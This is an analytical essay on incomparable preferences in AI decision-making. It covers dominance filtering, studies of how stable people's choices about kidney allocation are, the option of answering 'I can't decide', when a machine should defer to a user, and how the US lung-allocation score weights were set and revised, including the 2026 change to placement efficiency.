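Wang proposes the ensemble only as a concept and doesn't test it, but Marinescu, Razak and Wilson had already built something very similar. Their paper *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) describes a program for planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. Users state a few trade-offs they would accept, and the program ranks one plan above another only if that ranking follows from those statements. This requires the same ranking under all the weights consistent with what the user has said.

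In one example, an oil company is deciding whether to test a site and drill. Four plans are undominated, with expected payoff and environmental damage of (22.5, 17.56), (20, 14.2), (11, 12.78) and (0, 0). Suppose the user would accept 12 units of damage for a payoff of 50. The program can then discard the third plan, because the second adds 9 units of payoff for only 1.42 more damage, a better rate than the one the user would accept. The other three plans remain unranked.

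On larger problems, a little information about acceptable weights can turn an unmanageable list of options into a short one. Marinescu and colleagues generated random problems with two objectives, five decisions and 55 chance events. Using dominance alone, their program solved four of them within its limits and found an average of 10,422 undominated results. With two trade-offs added, it solved 76 and found an average of 90, with a median of 2. The averages cover different sets of problems, so the ratio between them is only rough.

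Given this work, Wang's claim that current agents are structurally unable to identify incomparability looks too strong. The claim holds for machines that must produce a single best score, but for over a decade there has been a program that leaves a pair unranked whenever permissible weights give conflicting rankings. Marinescu and colleagues didn't test whether those pairs are the ones people find hard. They used computer-generated random trade-offs and measured running time and the length of the list.

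*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for language models that would flag a conflict of values when separate reward models, one for each objective, rank the possible answers differently. It would check for missing information separately. Separating the two checks is sensible, but disagreement between objectives is the same as a lack of dominance, so the detector would also flag the Holocaust and the cake. Checking whether permissible *combinations* of the objectives disagree would fix that. In a pilot with 91 prompts and four models, only 13.7% of responses recognised and properly handled the conflict, disagreement or ambiguity. The pilot did not test the detector.

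A direct test of the ensemble would be fairly simple. Researchers could set each person's range from comparisons they find easy, offer new pairs, and slightly improve one option in each pair. If the ensemble works, people should disregard the improvement mainly in the pairs on which their permissible weights disagree. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test.

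## What people's answers reveal when they are asked to choose

A machine that hands a hard choice to a person still has to interpret the reply. If a traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona, the machine might record a preference, adjust its estimate of how much the traveller cares about money, and book Lisbon again next year. Each step assumes that the reply expresses a settled view. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly by asking people to choose which patient should receive a kidney.

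### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited volunteers to take part in up to ten online sessions over two weeks. In each session, the volunteers read about 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Three were easy, with almost everyone choosing the same patient, and three were meant to divide the group.

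The larger of two studies analysed answers from 52 people. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on the divisive pairs. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. On the first divisive pair, people gave their usual answer 85.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points between people. These figures imply about a one-in-five chance that two of a person's answers to that pair differ, which is higher than the rate at which people departed from their usual answer.

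Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the divisive pairs, they took 11 to 14 seconds on average to give their unusual answers and 9 or 10 to give their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in as many ways as those in the divisive pairs. Boerstler and colleagues found a better predictor by estimating each person's weights from all their choices. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' weighted totals were similar.

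In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when one patient had a single advantage and the other had seven, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided.

Both groups also looked for changes in how people decide by fitting a separate statistical model to each session. In the larger of Boerstler's studies, simple models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 83% of all possible pairs. But models of an artificial respondent who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so most of the disagreement probably came from fitting models to few answers. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change, because a person's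 models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. A machine should probably follow changes that come from further thought and ignore those that come from tiredness, but choices alone don't show which has happened.

These volunteers typically spent about seven seconds on a divisive pair and had nothing at stake. Someone choosing their own career would take longer and might choose more consistently. On Chang's account, a person's authority over a hard choice comes from committing to an option, which few people do in seven seconds. The results therefore show that one quick answer is weak evidence of what a person would decide on another day, but not that people lack authority over trade-offs.

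### How a wavering weight looks to a machine

People can also change their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with tiredness or error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, describes a person with two utilities, such as one for affordability and one for architecture, who finds some options incomparable. If a questionnaire forces this person to choose, they combine the two utilities using a weight. But they have no exact weight to use, so it wavers around an average from one question to the next. The probability that they pick x over y is then roughly

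Φ( x's average advantage / (spread of the weight × size of the conflict) ).

The average advantage is x's weighted total minus y's, using the average weight. The size of the conflict is the gap between x's lead on one utility and its lead on the other. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%.

If the traveller's weight on affordability averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, Lisbon (8, 5) averages 6.65 and Barcelona (5, 8) averages 6.35, an advantage of 0.3 for Lisbon. Lisbon leads by 3 on affordability and trails by 3 on architecture, so the size of the conflict is 6. The formula gives Lisbon a probability of Φ(0.3 / (6 × 0.1)), or 69%, so the traveller picks Barcelona about three times in ten. But they will practically never pick the overpriced Lisbon package over the direct booking, because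 no positive weight favours it.

A machine that assumes fixed weights will treat the Barcelona answers as mistakes, which affects whether it asks at all. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, a machine aims to maximise a person's utility and can act on its own recommendation, keep to the existing plan or defer to the person. If the machine is certain that the right weight is 0.55, booking Lisbon is worth 6.65. Asking is worth 0.69 × 6.65 + 0.31 × 6.35, or about 6.56, because under its model the traveller chooses "wrongly" 31% of the time. So it books Lisbon without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never the best action for a machine that is certain of the person's utility and models the person as prone to error.

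The machine has a reason to ask when it is unsure of the traveller's preferences. If it treats average weights of 0.35 and 0.75 as equally likely, booking Lisbon is still worth 6.65, but asking is worth about 7.07, because the traveller's answer will usually reflect the correct weight. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

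But uncertainty doesn't correct the underlying misreading. The certain machine calculated a loss of 0.09 from asking because it treated the traveller's average weight as the truth. If Lisbon and Barcelona are incomparable, the traveller loses nothing by choosing Barcelona. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to report that two options are incomparable, and machines to keep the utilities separate. They prove that no other action then dominates deferring to a consistent person, even for a machine that is certain. The guarantee is modest because such a machine still gains nothing by asking. If the person also makes real mistakes, another action dominates deferring again.

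Many systems offer no way to report incomparability. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns the weights different social groups put on values from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. People can prefer either behaviour or say they are indifferent, which the algorithm records as 0.5. A traveller who couldn't rank Lisbon and Barcelona would have to report indifference, even though they didn't judge the two cities equally good.

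### What people mean by a coin flip

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people may decline to choose. One group of 62 people answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney, and could leave the decision to a coin flip. Another group of 60 had to pick a patient. The table combines all 15 questions, and "majority choice" means the more popular patient in each.

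| | Majority choice | Minority choice | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Forced to choose | 83% | 17% | – |

If undecided people chose at random when forced, the majority share would have been about 77%, and if they chose as everyone else did, about 89%. The actual figure lies in between, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both explanations. Assuming the two groups were alike, about 71% of the people who would have asked for a coin flip picked the majority choice when forced. Forced answers from undecided people therefore partly reflect their leanings, but a machine that gives these answers the same weight as firm ones will overstate how sure people are.

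Another finding is a problem for dominance filters. Two patients differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. If drinking less counts as an advantage, the lighter drinker dominates, so a filter would discard the other patient before anyone saw the choice. Most people thought the difference was too small to decide who gets a kidney. They may have cared about fairness between the patients, which none of the scores measured.

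In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues compared explanations for indecision. Participants made 40 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Of the 132 people who could ask for a coin flip, 26 never did. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted several models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the rest:

| Model of when a person asks for a coin flip | People it fitted best |
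|---|---|
| The patients' totals are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high totals | 22 |
| The patients' totals are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low totals | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A general-purpose neural network, which does not explain the indecision, fitted best for 30 people, and two simpler baselines fitted best for the other six. These counts are rough, with only 20 answers fitted per person, but the model based on dominance fitted best for nobody. People are evidently willing to rank many pairs of patients in which each has some advantage, so a machine that asked about every such pair would ask many questions that its user finds easy.

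The word "coin" may also have affected the results, because some people dislike lotteries and others see them as a fair way to settle even an easy choice. Dickerson and colleagues warn that wording and response format can change how much indecision people express, and that norms of indecision may differ outside the Western populations from which most of their human data came.

### Letting people say that they can't decide

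A person who keeps changing their answer may be torn or hardly care. Benavoli's formula depends only on the ratio between the average advantage and the size of the conflict. A traveller choosing between holidays that score (8, 5) and (7.9, 5.1) would therefore switch exactly as often as one choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, although much less is at stake.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict. They suppose that each person has several priorities and adds up the weighted evidence for each option without letting one side cancel the other. A person with little evidence on either side is indifferent, as most people would be about whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person with a lot of evidence on both sides is in conflict, as they might be if the trolley threatened either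 their mother or 1,000 strangers.

Some evidence suggests that people do feel such conflict. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews in which people talked through three kidney choices each. They found signs of indecision in 18 interviews, eight of which showed them in at least two of the three choices. They counted hedging and self-correction as signs, though people also do both when merely thinking aloud. But one participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

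Flanigan and Si then simulated what a machine learns when it forces such people to choose. Each simulated person had five priorities, and the machine assumed that every answer reflected a weighted total with some random noise. The simulated people broke this assumption only when they were undecided. The table shows how much worse the machine's choices were than the best ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available:

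| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important priority alone | 1.1% | 17% |
| In favour of the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are negligible for most purposes, and a designer who only wants good choices on typical cases could accept them. The machine's estimates of what people cared about were worse, with weights off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. These errors matter if someone uses the weights to explain a person's values or applies them to unusual cases.

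Allowing an "undecided" answer greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's weights. Flanigan and Si measured error by adding up the differences between the learned and true weights, which can total at most 2. With a moderate amount of indecision, a machine that accepted undecided answers got the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the error was still 0.16 for a machine that forced a choice, even though the simulated people's answers matched its model exactly, and 0.34 for one that threw away the undecided answers. Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "I can't decide" button would be enough for that purpose.

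Letting people answer "I can't decide" can reveal more about their priorities than forcing them to choose. Suppose a traveller can decide between Lisbon and Barcelona only if the evidence for one exceeds the evidence for the other by at least 40% of the total. Ignoring noise, "I can't decide" means that the traveller's weight on affordability is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the traveller chooses Lisbon, the weight is at least 0.7, whereas a forced choice of Lisbon would show only that it is at least 0.5.

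The benefit in practice may be smaller. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, while real people might report indecision to avoid thinking. The machine also chose the most informative questions it could, and the extra answer might help less if questions were random. When indecision was most extreme, the machine that forced people to choose learned faster, but only because the simulation assumed that forced answers remained well behaved.

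Flanigan and Si also assume that each person has exact weights, which many defenders of incomparability deny. They are careful not to claim that people most prefer the rule with the highest weighted total. A designer should be equally careful, because learning a user's weights quickly doesn't entitle a machine to use them on choices the user said they couldn't make.

### Priorities that single cases hide

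Some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions, and people can't express them one case at a time. Here is an example adapted from Flanigan and Si. Suppose someone has one food parcel to give away this week and another next week, and a cousin and a neighbour both need food. The giver mainly wants each of them to get one, with a weight of 0.9 on equality, and slightly favours family, with a weight of 0.1.

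Suppose a giver has to tell a machine whether this week's parcel should go to their cousin or their neighbour. Equality favours whichever of them won't get next week's parcel, but the giver doesn't know who that will be. The reasons of equality are therefore equally strong on both sides, and the giver chooses the cousin because of a slight preference for family. The same reasoning gives the same answer for next week. From these answers the machine infers that the cousin should get both parcels, which scores 0.10 by the giver's own priorities, while sharing them scores 0.95.

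Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out like this in every case, it does not affect the answers, so no method can recover its weight from such answers alone, however many questions are asked. Other priorities affect the answers in a misleading way. Someone who wants the cousin to receive 55% of the parcels will also lean towards the cousin in each single case, so a machine can fit their answers with a rule that gives the neighbour no parcels.

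These results depend on the giver not knowing what happens in the other cases. Someone who remembers that the cousin got last week's parcel will choose the neighbour this week. A machine can therefore reduce the problem by showing what it has already done, or by asking people to compare whole schedules. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, in words or through structured questions, and using comparisons only to estimate how much each priority matters. They leave the details to future work. Users would have to do more at the start, and Chaput's questionnaire suggests that they may struggle to state what they want in the abstract.

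### What a chooser needs to see

Unstable answers are probably a bigger problem with long lists. Suppose someone works through a list by comparing the best option so far with the next one, and departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. Chaput's agent showed an average of four options after removing near-duplicates. With four options, the chance that all three comparisons match the person's usual answers is 64%. With the 16 options that the agent's dominance filter left on average, the chance falls to 10%. Real users should do better, because most lists contain some easy comparisons. The kidney studies tested only pairs, so they don't show how people handle a list.

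Benavoli and colleagues cite research that explains many human choices as a two-stage process. People first shortlist the options that no other option beats, then choose among them by some other criterion, often partly at random. A dominance filter can do the shortlisting, but the person still needs to know enough about the remaining options to apply their own criterion, and the scores may not include that information.

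*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated submarine that collects treasure. The two objectives are the treasure's value and the time taken to reach it. On the resulting Pareto front, policies with similar scores can send the submarine in opposite directions. A user who saw only the scores would see little difference between these policies, but if the waters on the left belonged to another country, the direction could matter more than either objective.

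Mone and colleagues' method automatically finds pairs of policies that score alike but behave very differently. They record 50 runs of each policy on the front and use a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers describing its movement pattern. They average the lists for each policy, then check whether policies that are neighbours by score are also neighbours by behaviour. An analyst receives the pairs that score alike but behave very differently. The method can't determine whether a difference matters, because that depends on things nobody included in the objectives, and they deliberately leave that judgement to people.

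This check partly addresses the worry about missing objectives, as with the user who likes being self-sufficient. But it compares only policies already on the front. A designer could run the same check on narrowly dominated options before removing them.

The method also suggests a way to shorten a list without hiding real alternatives. When two policies score alike, showing one is enough if they also behave alike. Otherwise the user should see both, with a description or a short recording of what each would do. Chaput's agent already does something similar with single actions, but it doesn't compare their consequences over a day or a week.

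### Reusing one answer

A bad answer does more harm when a system remembers and repeats it. Chaput's agent, for example, can apply one choice to hundreds of later dilemmas. Suppose a user would give their usual answer 86% of the time, and the same dilemma comes up 400 times. If the agent asked every time, about 56 answers would differ from the user's usual one, but if it asked once and reused the answer, there would be a 14% chance that all 400 would differ.

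Asking three times on different days and following the majority would reduce that chance to about 5%. Whether the three answers match is also some evidence of how firm the preference is. Someone who gives their usual answer 99% of the time will answer the same way three times in a row 97% of the time. For the user at 86% the figure is 64%, and for someone who is evenly torn it is 25%. Three matching answers therefore don't prove that a preference is firm, but a split is a good reason to offer "I can't decide" or to ask again before acting on anything important. For a trivial choice, taking the first answer without asking again would be more sensible.

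When someone's answers vary because the options are incomparable, the most frequent answer is no more correct than the others. The agent can still repeat an earlier choice, which may protect the user from a money pump. But it should record that choice as a selection, not a preference, so that it doesn't use the choice to estimate how the user weighs the objectives or to predict what they want elsewhere. Recording the date and the available options would also help the agent judge when to ask again.

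Repeating one answer can also defeat a priority about the overall pattern of choices, as it did for the delivery truck with two clients. Before saving an answer, the machine could show what would happen if it repeated that answer each time, and offer to alternate instead.

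## Should trade-offs be made explicit, and who should decide them?

The answers a machine collects from its user can affect people it never asked. If one building's energy agent learns to put comfort first, it may draw more power from the grid that the neighbours share. This raises the questions of whether someone should state the trade-off openly and who should settle it. These questions are separate, because a company can publish weights that a single engineer chose, and an elected committee can agree on weights in private.

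### What people gain from openness

Laws often give officials several aims without saying how to balance them. A housing law might require a council to help those in greatest need and to keep families close together. An official can pursue both aims case by case without deciding how much extra need outweighs living near family, but a programmer who has to rank 5,000 applicants must decide. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, observe that having to make objectives explicit may expose policy trade-offs that were previously implicit and obscured.

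Once the council publishes its points, an applicant who loses can check whether it applied them correctly, and can separately argue that the points themselves are wrong. If the points aren't published, the applicant can't tell whether the council made an error or just has different values.

Stating trade-offs also helps an organisation notice when its decisions are inconsistent. Suppose a road agency spends €5 million on a junction that will prevent one death, and turns down five other schemes that would each prevent one death for €1 million. It could have prevented five deaths for the same money. This is easy to miss when each decision rests on an official's overall impression.

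However, published points can't anticipate every case. An applicant with relatives nearby may be trying to get away from them. Coyle (2020), in *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy*, argues that nobody can reduce law and regulation to clearly stated goals for an algorithm to optimise, which makes it more important for agencies that use such algorithms to govern them openly. The council would need to publish how people can ask for an exception as well as how it awards points.

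### What openness can cost

Vague aims let people cooperate when they disagree about principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the results incompletely theorised agreements. Two councillors might approve the same housing law, one because she cares about need and the other because he cares about families. If they first had to agree on how many points to give each concern, they might never pass it.

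In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argue that a society that believes life is priceless still has to ration the means of saving it, and that rationing openly seems to betray that belief. They distinguish deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who receives it. A society can hide the first decision by treating the shortage as a fact of nature, even when more money would reduce it. It can make the second through markets, political bodies, lotteries, custom, or juries that don't have to give reasons. The values each method sacrifices eventually become apparent, so societies tend to move from one method to another.

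Kidney dialysis in the United States followed this course. In the early 1960s a committee of mostly lay people in Seattle chose which patients would get access to the few dialysis machines. Press reports that it had considered factors such as income and churchgoing caused an outcry, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. The trade-off then moved into the federal budget, where it is harder to see who loses. But the patients who would otherwise have died gained a great deal from the publicity, and Calabresi and Bobbitt themselves count honesty among the values at stake.

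Experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) show how strongly people can react to an explicit trade-off. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, Robert could spend $1 million on Johnny's operation or on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Tetlock's group calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value, a child's life, against money. In the other version, a tragic trade-off, Robert had to decide which of two equally sick boys would get the only available liver. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose, and whether he found the decision quick and easy or slow and difficult.

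When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and saving money, participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. So people want a decision-maker to think hard about some trade-offs and refuse even to consider others. A designer who publishes a weight for money against lives is likely to be judged badly for having considered that trade-off.

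This gives organisations a motive to hide their trade-offs, but it doesn't mean the trade-offs are wrong. Better equipment and more doctors would presumably save other patients. If the researchers had named a girl who would die without the new equipment, the same $1 million choice would have looked tragic. An organisation that has to publish an unpopular weight can therefore help people judge it by describing what the money would buy. The description has to be true, because an organisation could also claim to be helping other patients when it is only cutting its budget.

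Publishing the weights also removes some of the relief that Danaher hopes machines will bring, because whoever approves the weights knows what they have chosen.

### Liver policies and one exchange rate

Organ allocation in the United States shows how much a map of the options can contribute. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven kinds of policy for distributing livers, using American patient records from 2010 and 2011 and running each simulation 20 times. One kind ranks most patients by a simple formula:

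score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

The usual measure of urgency is the MELD score, which rises with the severity of liver disease. Suppose one patient scores 30 and is 100 miles away, another scores 34 and is 600 miles away, and λ is the number of points subtracted per mile. If λ is 0.01, the nearer patient ranks first, by 29 to 28. If λ is 0.005, the sicker patient ranks first, by 31 to 29.5. If λ is zero, distance doesn't count. The dispute about geography is therefore about how many points to subtract per mile, and λ makes that number explicit.

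The simulations can't determine what λ should be, and Bertsimas and colleagues left that to policymakers, as Wang describes. In February 2020 the network that runs American transplantation introduced another of the seven kinds of policy, acuity circles, which give priority to patients within fixed distances of the donor hospital. Critics objected that these circles ignore population. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, a circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while the same circle around Salt Lake City is mostly thinly populated. Bertsimas and colleagues had also simulated circles that expand until they contain a set number of patients. Choosing between fixed and expanding circles means deciding what geographic fairness is before deciding how much it is worth.

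When they kept the existing regions but replaced MELD with a machine-learned estimate of each patient's risk of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant, deaths in the simulation fell by an average of 418 a year. Better predictions can sometimes save more lives than a different exchange rate would, and people who disagree about the exchange rate can still agree to use better predictions.

### How the United States set its lung weights

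For lungs, the network went further and published a full set of weights. Since March 2023 every candidate has received a composite score, which is a weighted sum of ratings between 0 and 1. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes how Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues helped the network's lung committee choose the weights.

They thought it would be a mistake to ask the committee for weights directly. Few people have any intuition about whether distance should count for 10% or 15% of a score, but they do have views about deaths, flights and unequal access. The group therefore worked backwards from outcomes:

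1. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and simulated each one 20 times, recording 47 outcomes, such as deaths on the waiting list and the median distance an organ travelled.
2. They fitted simple functions that predict each outcome from the weights, which replaced a slow simulator with a calculation that takes seconds.
3. They asked for the weights that give the fewest deaths for a given limit on distance, then changed the limit and repeated the calculation to trace a curve.

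On that curve, giving less weight to distance saved lives, but with sharply diminishing returns once the weight fell to about 10%. The committee adopted 10%. On a second curve, transplant rates for children levelled off once their priority weight reached 15% to 20%, so the committee chose 20% instead of the 30% that an informal analysis had suggested. The extra ten points would have reduced adults' priority with almost no benefit to children.

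The 10% figure is partly a value judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting lungs travel 50 miles further prevents 60 deaths, the next 50 miles prevent 20, and the next 50 prevent 10. The returns diminish, but somebody still has to decide whether ten lives are worth the last 50 miles. The committee had also made value judgements before anyone drew the curve. It wanted urgency and expected survival after a transplant to count equally, and the optimised policies could not widen existing gaps between blood types or heights. Data quality also mattered, because the researchers focused on waiting-list deaths partly because their data predicted survival after a transplant less well.

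### What happened after adoption

The chair of the lung committee presented official forecasts in 2021, in slides published as the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021). Reports from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees transplantation, give early results. The forecasts compare simulations of the old and new rules, while the results compare the periods before and after the change:

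| Measure | Forecast | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance in nautical miles | 195 to 353 | 193 to 344 |
| Waiting-list deaths | 435 to 260, a fall of 40% | 24 to 17 removals for death or severe illness per 100 patient-years, a fall of 29% |
| Access by blood type | Less variation | Transplants for type O fell from 308 to 276 |

The simulation's forecast for distance was very accurate, but its forecast for blood type was wrong because, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, it left out the step that screens for incompatible blood types. People with type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, and they make up about half the waiting list. Their transplants fell by about 10% while the total rose by 16%. The network changed the points for blood type in September 2023, and HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous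 distribution policy* records that transplant rates for type O then rose.

The fall in deaths reported in HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* may overstate the new score's lasting effect. In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Valapour, Masotti and colleagues found that deaths before transplant fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024. They suggest that the sickest patients quickly received lungs under the new score, which temporarily left a healthier group on the list. The overall transplant rate reached a record in 2024, and deaths among the sickest patients were 37% lower than in 2015. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of a growing supply of donors.

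The blood type mistake is an example of false precision. The published weights added up to exactly 100 and came from 200,000 simulations, but all the simulations shared the same omission. Still, publication helped limit the damage. The network had stated what it expected, began monitoring straight away, and corrected the problem within seven months. If doctors had been balancing the same factors in their heads, a 10% fall for one blood type might have gone unnoticed for years.

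Weights also reveal only part of a trade-off. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) point out in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* that the urgency rating rises very steeply as expected survival falls. Patients expected to survive a year or more on the list get less than 10% of the available urgency points, while those with only a few days left get all of them. Someone who knew only that urgency counts for 25% would have little idea how the score treats a patient likely to live for six months. To make the trade-off explicit, the network also has to publish the rating scales, and preferably some worked examples.

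### The dispute over five points

In November 2025 the network's board voted to raise the weight on distance, which the score calls placement efficiency, from 10% to 15%. The change took effect in May 2026 as an emergency measure, and HRSA (2026) invited public comments until 3 July. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights:

| Part of the score | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
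|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Difficulty of finding a match | 15 | 14.1666 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.8889 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The four decimal places come from multiplying each old weight by 85/90 to make room for the extra five points, not from any careful measurement of what urgency is worth.

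A small change in weights can decide who gets a lung. Take two adults who differ only in urgency and distance. The first is close to the donor hospital, with ratings of 0.2 for urgency and 0.9 for placement. The second is sicker and further away, with ratings of 0.5 and 0.3. Under the old weights the second patient wins by 15.5 points to 14. Under the new ones the first wins by about 18.2 to 16.3. In general, the new weights reverse the order whenever the sicker patient's lead in urgency is between 40% and about 64% of the other patient's lead in placement. (The board also replaced the distance scale, so real ratings will have changed too.)

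HRSA made the change because allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the list, had risen. Its preliminary analysis found that this rise correlated with the introduction of the score. Transplants are harder to arrange when lungs have to travel a long way, and people under time pressure may skip down the list to find a hospital that will take the organ. If so, staff were already giving logistics more weight than the published score did, but without the score's transparency. HRSA expects the new weights to improve compliance but not to end the practice.

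The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' group, replied that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself. It cited modelling that predicted the change would increase deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match. It also says that the lung committee opposed the change unanimously and that the board skipped the usual public comment before voting. A consortium of New York transplant centres complained in its comment to HRSA that the board had shared no comparable modelling.

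The existing evidence counted against the board. The official simulations in 2021 had compared weights of 10%, 15% and 20%, and the committee reported in its slides that lower weights meant fewer deaths, with the largest differences above 10%. But the network's simulator models doctors as accepting and declining organs as they did under earlier rules, so it couldn't test the board's claim that the score had changed people's behaviour. The board therefore had a reason to doubt the old forecasts but no good estimate to replace them.

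Many of the public comments resemble the reactions in Tetlock's experiment. One caregiver wrote that "medical need should ALWAYS be prioritized over efficiency". Taken literally, that would rule out the original 10% as well. Efficiency can also save lives if it means fewer lungs go to waste, a concern that LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs from donors, raised in a comment to HRSA. The trade-off is therefore partly tragic, though the name "placement efficiency" makes it sound taboo.

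Publishing the weights let patients' groups see exactly what had changed and explain why they objected, as supporters of publication would hope, but it gave the groups no power over the decision. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* reports that the agency has told the network to stop developing similar scores for other organs until it has dealt with out-of-sequence allocation.

### Choices throughout a system's design

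The argument over five percentage points concerned only one stage of the system. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that such choices arise whenever people specify, build and run a system. They borrow Chang's idea of parity but apply it to groups, whose members have different interests and unequal power. They describe four kinds of work, each with its own dilemma, and the lung score has examples of all of them:

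| Work | Dilemma | Example from the lung score |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the problem | Including enough people while still reaching a decision | Who sits on the committee, and whether its advice binds the board |
| Choosing what to represent | Leaving out something important or representing it badly | Using height to estimate lung size |
| Optimising | Meeting the specification while also working in practice | Tuning weights on a simulator that ignored blood type |
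| Putting the system to use | Letting people leave or giving them a say | Public comments, and staff who depart from the list |

People have a stronger claim to a say in a system's trade-offs when they are less able to leave it. This matters most for lung allocation, because a patient who needs a lung has no other national waiting list to join, whereas a customer who dislikes a shopping agent can use another one.

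Dobbe and colleagues want permanent channels for dissent, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that dissent shows when a democracy's laws need changing. A survey of preferences can't replace these channels, because respondents can only choose among options its designers thought of. Someone with type O blood who notices that fewer lungs are arriving knows something that no survey question about weights would have revealed. Dobbe and colleagues also want to preserve the option of not building a system if people continue to object.

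They say much less about how to end an argument. Some people will object to any set of lung weights, and the network can't stop allocating lungs while it deliberates. Those with the time and money to organise may also dominate a channel that is open to everyone. A workable version would need deadlines and a duty to answer objections in writing. In the lung case, the channel opened only after the board had voted, when those in charge had the least reason to change their minds.

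### Who should settle the trade-off

A sensible starting point is that people should decide the trade-offs whose downsides they bear. This supports letting users choose their own holiday or career. It gives less support to letting one user's answers decide anything that affects others, particularly as people often give different answers on different days.

Developers settle many trade-offs simply because they are the first to face them. Wang notes that engineers tune a self-driving car's weights to make it drive reliably in many conditions, and that nobody presents the results as a defensible view of how to distribute risk. Yet a weight that makes the ride smoother may also make the car pass closer to cyclists. Developers are best placed to find and report such side effects, but they have much less claim to decide how much risk cyclists should bear for a passenger's comfort. They also have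 a commercial interest in favoring the passenger.

Experts can map the options and leave the choice to others, as in the liver study. This division of labour is attractive, but the two jobs are hard to separate completely. The lung researchers, for example, had to decide which outcomes to record and which limits to impose before they could produce a curve. A public body that receives such a map should therefore ask what would happen under other limits, a question that the fast calculations of Papalexopoulos and colleagues make it possible to answer.

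For a shared resource, a public body has the best claim to make the final decision, because it can hear from everyone affected and they can hold it responsible afterwards. It need not follow its experts on every point. The lung board was entitled to care more about logistics than its committee did, since no simulation could show that 10% was correct. But whether a change will cause more deaths is a factual question, and the committee knew more about it. A board that overrules expert advice should at least publish how many extra deaths it expects and why it accepts them.

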